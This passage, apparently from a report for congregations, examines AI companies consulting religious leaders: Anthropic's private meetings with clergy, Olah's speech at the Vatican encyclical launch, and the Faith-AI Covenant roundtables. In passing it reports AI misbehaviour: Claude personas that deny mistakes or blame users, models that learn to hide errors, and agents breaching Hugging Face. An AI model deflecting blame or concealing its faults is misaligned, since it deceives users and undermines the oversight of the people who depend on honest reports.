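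A congregation can also turn the money down. Twelve members can read the four clauses over two evenings with someone in the congregation who works in software, and the only expense is coffee. But they may struggle to find anyone who can explain exactly how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and for a small church, that expertise is most of what a grant would buy.

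## When AI companies consult religious leaders

Campaigners court clergy, and the AI companies that the sample policy would bind ask them for advice. It is an open question whether this makes the companies answerable to anyone or only improves their reputation. A company that consults a rabbi takes on no duty of accountability, because it can ignore his advice. But the advice might change what the company builds, so the details of the consultations matter.

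### Anthropic's private meetings

Vatican officials have talked with technology executives since about 2016, in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). Anthropic's outreach began in the autumn of 2025 with Christopher Olah, a co-founder who leads its research into what happens inside AI models. Olah, who grew up evangelical and has left Christianity, wanted to discuss whether AI might be conscious and looked for a Catholic moral theologian who would be a "safe person to talk about this really strange issue with". The philosopher Peter Singer put him in touch with Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist known for his work on the treatment of animals. These details come from a New York Times investigation by Elizabeth Dias, republished by The Indian Express,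 for which she interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers.

Camosy brought in Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, who visited the company in December with Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and named Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture and education office among the document's outside commenters.

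The meetings then grew. In late March, about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders spent two days with Anthropic. They discussed how Claude should respond to grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. A meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i venture capitalist, attended at least one April session and described it warmly in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026). The company also consulted Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, according to Ramesh's *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (2026).

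Anthropic wanted two things from its guests. It presented the first publicly in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which says the company had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about how good character forms, and that it was not trying to align Claude with any one tradition. Dias revealed the second aim, which was to get religious thinkers to consider that Claude might be conscious.

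Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company asked them to keep key parts of many conversations confidential. Even so, several participants have since described the meetings in detail to reporters.

### What the participants said afterward

Green found the company sincere. "It's not ethics washing," he says in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, and he thinks religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if it were pretending. But he also recalls people at his meeting wondering "what do we do with this information now that we have it."

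Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar of AI ethics and former computer engineer, sent Anthropic a 35-page critique that questioned, among other things, whose values Claude would have. He says in The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values* that Olah's team implied a very high probability that Claude is conscious. When he raised the moral problem this would create, he says, they answered that every lab was doing the same and that they were at least nice to their models. Navon replied, "So you are nice slave owners," and told them they should be freeing the slaves.

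In the same article, Camosy denies that anyone tried to push participants toward a conclusion, and Olah told Dias that he is "genuinely uncertain". These accounts could all be honest, because the guests attended different meetings and a scientist who thinks he is laying out evidence can sound as if he is recruiting. Still, Dias reports that many participants arrived skeptical and left ready to take AI consciousness seriously, and that at least a few became converts. Some outsiders are likely to be persuaded when a company's scientists show them evidence they can't check.

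Christopher Hale, a Catholic critic of Anthropic, writes in Letters from Leo's *NYT* that Camosy began deeply skeptical, came away from the company with more questions than answers, and settled on a firm no after talking with colleagues in his field. His case is a good reason to let guests discuss what they hear with people the company hasn't invited.

The companies' motive is hard to judge. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, told The Indian Express that some technology leaders use religious language to attract attention and investment. That may be true, but as Navon replied, a company that convinced the public its product was conscious would have trouble defending its business.

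### Olah at the encyclical's launch

Popes don't usually attend the launches of their own encyclicals, which are normally held in the Vatican press room. Pope Leo spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal event in the main auditorium, where Olah shared the program with cardinals and two theologians, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pope and Co-Founder of Anthropic to Launch Pontiff's AI Encyclical* (2026). Cardinal Michael Czerny had first invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined.

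Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical, was alarmed by the pope's denial that AI has experiences, and proposed that Anthropic withdraw from the launch, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026). He still went because he felt responsible for voicing his concerns. Hale adds that, according to two of the Times's sources, Olah and his team then privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. Paragraph 99, which contains the denial, did not change, but this is weak evidence that the Vatican was firm, because Leo had signed the encyclical ten days before the launch and it was probably too late to revise it.

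In his speech, which Anthropic (2026) published in full, Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He also named three subjects on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed: sharing AI's gains with the global poor, what it would mean for people and families to flourish, and the nature of AI models. He reported finding internal states in these models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief, and said he didn't know what that meant. According to the Vatican's transcript, Leo thanked him by name and accepted his "invitation to walk together".

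Each side gave the other some credibility. Camosy expected Olah's presence to make Silicon Valley take the encyclical more seriously. Anthropic got a seat beside the pope without making any commitment, and National Catholic Reporter points out that it hasn't signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. In the same publication, Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in Catholic meetings with AI developers, warned against seeing the invitation as a blessing on the company. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* rejects the idea of a partnership because the encyclical criticizes companies like Anthropic. In the passage on alignment, for example, Leo objects to a few people choosing AI's values.

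Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology had a more specific worry. He told reporters that the Vatican might seem to endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as its makers can understand its thinking, even if they can't control it. An inspector who could read a system's intentions but not stop it would not satisfy the sample policy's fourth clause.

Anthropic had already received more practical help from Catholics. In February the Trump administration penalized the company for refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, 14 Catholic theologians and scholars, led by Camosy and including Green, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They had good Catholic grounds, since the Church wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons. But Camosy and Green had been in private talks with Anthropic for months,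 which a judge weighing their moral authority would want to know.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

Anthropic chose its own guests, but outside groups convene the Faith-AI Covenant, which includes several companies. The organizers are the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that works against extremism and human trafficking, and Precognition, a London firm that advises businesses and governments on AI. Joanna Shields, who runs Precognition, worked at Google and Facebook before becoming a British minister. At the first roundtable, in New York on April 30, 2026, she hoped for an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies would abide by, The Indian Express reports. Most accounts of the later meetings come from the organizers (EIN Presswire, *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience*, 2026) and the United Arab Emirates' state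 news agency (WAM, *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices*, 2026).

| Roundtable, 2026 | Companies named | Some of the religious bodies | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, April 30 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Hindu Temple Society of North America, Sikh Coalition, Baha'i International Community, Greek Orthodox Archdiocese, Latter-day Saints | Building morality and ethics into AI |
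| Paris, June 26 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | Holy See, Chief Rabbinate of France, Supreme Council of Muslims in Germany, European Buddhist Union | People turning to AI for guidance, deepfakes, radicalization |
| Nairobi, October 13 | None by name | All Africa Conference of Churches, Evangelical Alliance of Kenya | Young people, extremist recruitment, African languages |

WAM announced on December 3 that the organizers had scheduled a fourth meeting for the next day in Singapore. The organizers plan to launch the covenant in Abu Dhabi in 2027. They say it will contain principles and "voluntary commitments", so it will be no more binding on companies than the companies' September accord with President Trump.

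The conveners also have their own interests. Their model is the Emirates, which invests heavily in AI, and Precognition's clients include businesses at the frontier of the technology. Shields said in Nairobi that the purpose is "not to slow innovation". Leo called a slower pace a form of care, so the Holy See, which sent representatives to Paris, has reason to ask whether the drafters will consider that view. Another difficulty is that religious communities "see priorities differently", as Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis said. A text that has to satisfy all of them and four technology companies could easily end up as vague as "AI must be reliable".

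### The case for talking

The best reason for clergy to accept an AI company's invitation is the access it gives them. Green's group spent time with the people who train Claude and learned that the model can take on different personas, some of which deny their mistakes or blame the user. Few clergy would have found that out for themselves, and clergy who understand it can ask legislators better questions about testing.

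Talks can also give religious leaders early warning. By April, Olah was privately telling people that within 12 to 18 months AI might help make biological weapons. A bishop who hears such a forecast has time to prepare his people and press for rules, if he is free to repeat it.

Religious advice may also improve the product. Green noticed that text from the internet contains very little forgiveness, so a model trained on it may not learn that forgiveness is possible. Faith leaders suggested giving Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession, in which it could admit a fault and be forgiven. A Catholic may find the comparison offensive, since Leo teaches that AI has no conscience. But the engineering idea doesn't depend on the theology. A model that has learned only that mistakes are punished might learn to hide them, and researchers could test whether a different kind of training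 makes it more honest. Pastors also have experience talking to widows, and legislators would find it hard to write a statute on how a chatbot should do so.

### The case against

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the companies' outreach "a distraction" at best, and thinks that at worst it diverts attention from things that matter. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that the talks treat the technology as a given, when people should first ask whether to build it at all.

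The charge that these talks distract from regulation fits some of them better than others. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation, so it can hardly be using clergy to keep Congress from regulating AI, though critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks say it wants rules that favor it. After company experts briefed the US bishops in September, the bishops still asked Congress for safeguards. The risk of distraction is greater with the Faith-AI Covenant. "Regulation can't keep up with this," Shields said in New York, and a company that has signed voluntary commitments in Abu Dhabi could later cite them as a reason not to pass a law.

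Anthropic can fairly be criticized for consulting religious leaders selectively. Green, McGuire and Tighe, whom it credited in Claude's constitution, belong to one small network. Santa Clara's ethics center and Tighe's Vatican office jointly run the institute that McGuire helped found. Olah sought out Camosy because he seemed open-minded. The later meetings were broader, but the company still decided who spoke for each tradition. An anthropologist warns in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) that the practice can favor some traditions and distort others. Coeckelbergh adds that American companies then export the chosen values to the rest of the world.

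Secrecy does the most damage because it weakens the arguments for attending at all. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to protect unpublished research, and its scientists may speak more freely in private. But Olah asked at the Vatican for critics who will tell the labs when they are failing, and a critic who may not describe what he saw can tell only the lab. Anyone who signs a confidentiality agreement should insist on an end date and an exception for dangers to the public.

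Hale also objects to the hospitality. Guests ate at an expensive tasting-menu restaurant and went home with a thank-you note, a coffee mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. Such hospitality can make guests feel rude for speaking bluntly, even if it rarely changes a theologian's opinion.

Of the tests for instrumentalising, Anthropic does best on sincerity, since even Hale thinks Olah acted in good faith. It does fairly well on disagreement, because Navon and Camosy both rejected positions the company seemed to hold and nobody has reported that it shut them out. It does worse on the agenda, which it largely set, and on what religious communities gain. Camosy and Green can share what they learned with their students, apart from whatever the agreements cover, but a congregation in Ohio gets nothing from a private seminar in San Francisco.

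### What real influence would look like

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say, and would rather judge what they do. For consultations, the most useful evidence is published advice, recorded dissent, and changes to products or policies.

Readers of Claude's constitution can see who commented on it, but not what each person advised or whether the company listened. With Navon's permission, Anthropic could publish his 35 pages alongside a reply to each point. The covenant's drafters could let signatories attach reservations, and could name the groups that took part but declined to sign. These records would also protect participants from having their attendance used as proof of agreement.

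The closest these consultations have come to changing a product is an experiment that Anthropic described in May. In a session on neuroscience and character, scholars repeatedly discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and it misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when the researchers built the tool into its decision-making. Anthropic said it didn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause, and promised more results.

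Consultation did affect research here, but that doesn't show that the company will accept unwelcome advice. Anthropic already wanted Claude to behave better, and the reminder repeats commitments that Anthropic chose. The refusal to supply autonomous weapons doesn't show that the theologians influenced the company either, because it came before their brief. Better evidence would be a sacrifice the company made after its advisers asked for it, such as delaying a model, dropping a profitable companion feature for children, or giving outside testers a new power.

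Wagman (2026) notes that Amodei has said AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future. If he means it, Anthropic could publish a yearly list of what its religious advisers asked for, what it did, and, most usefully, what it refused and why.
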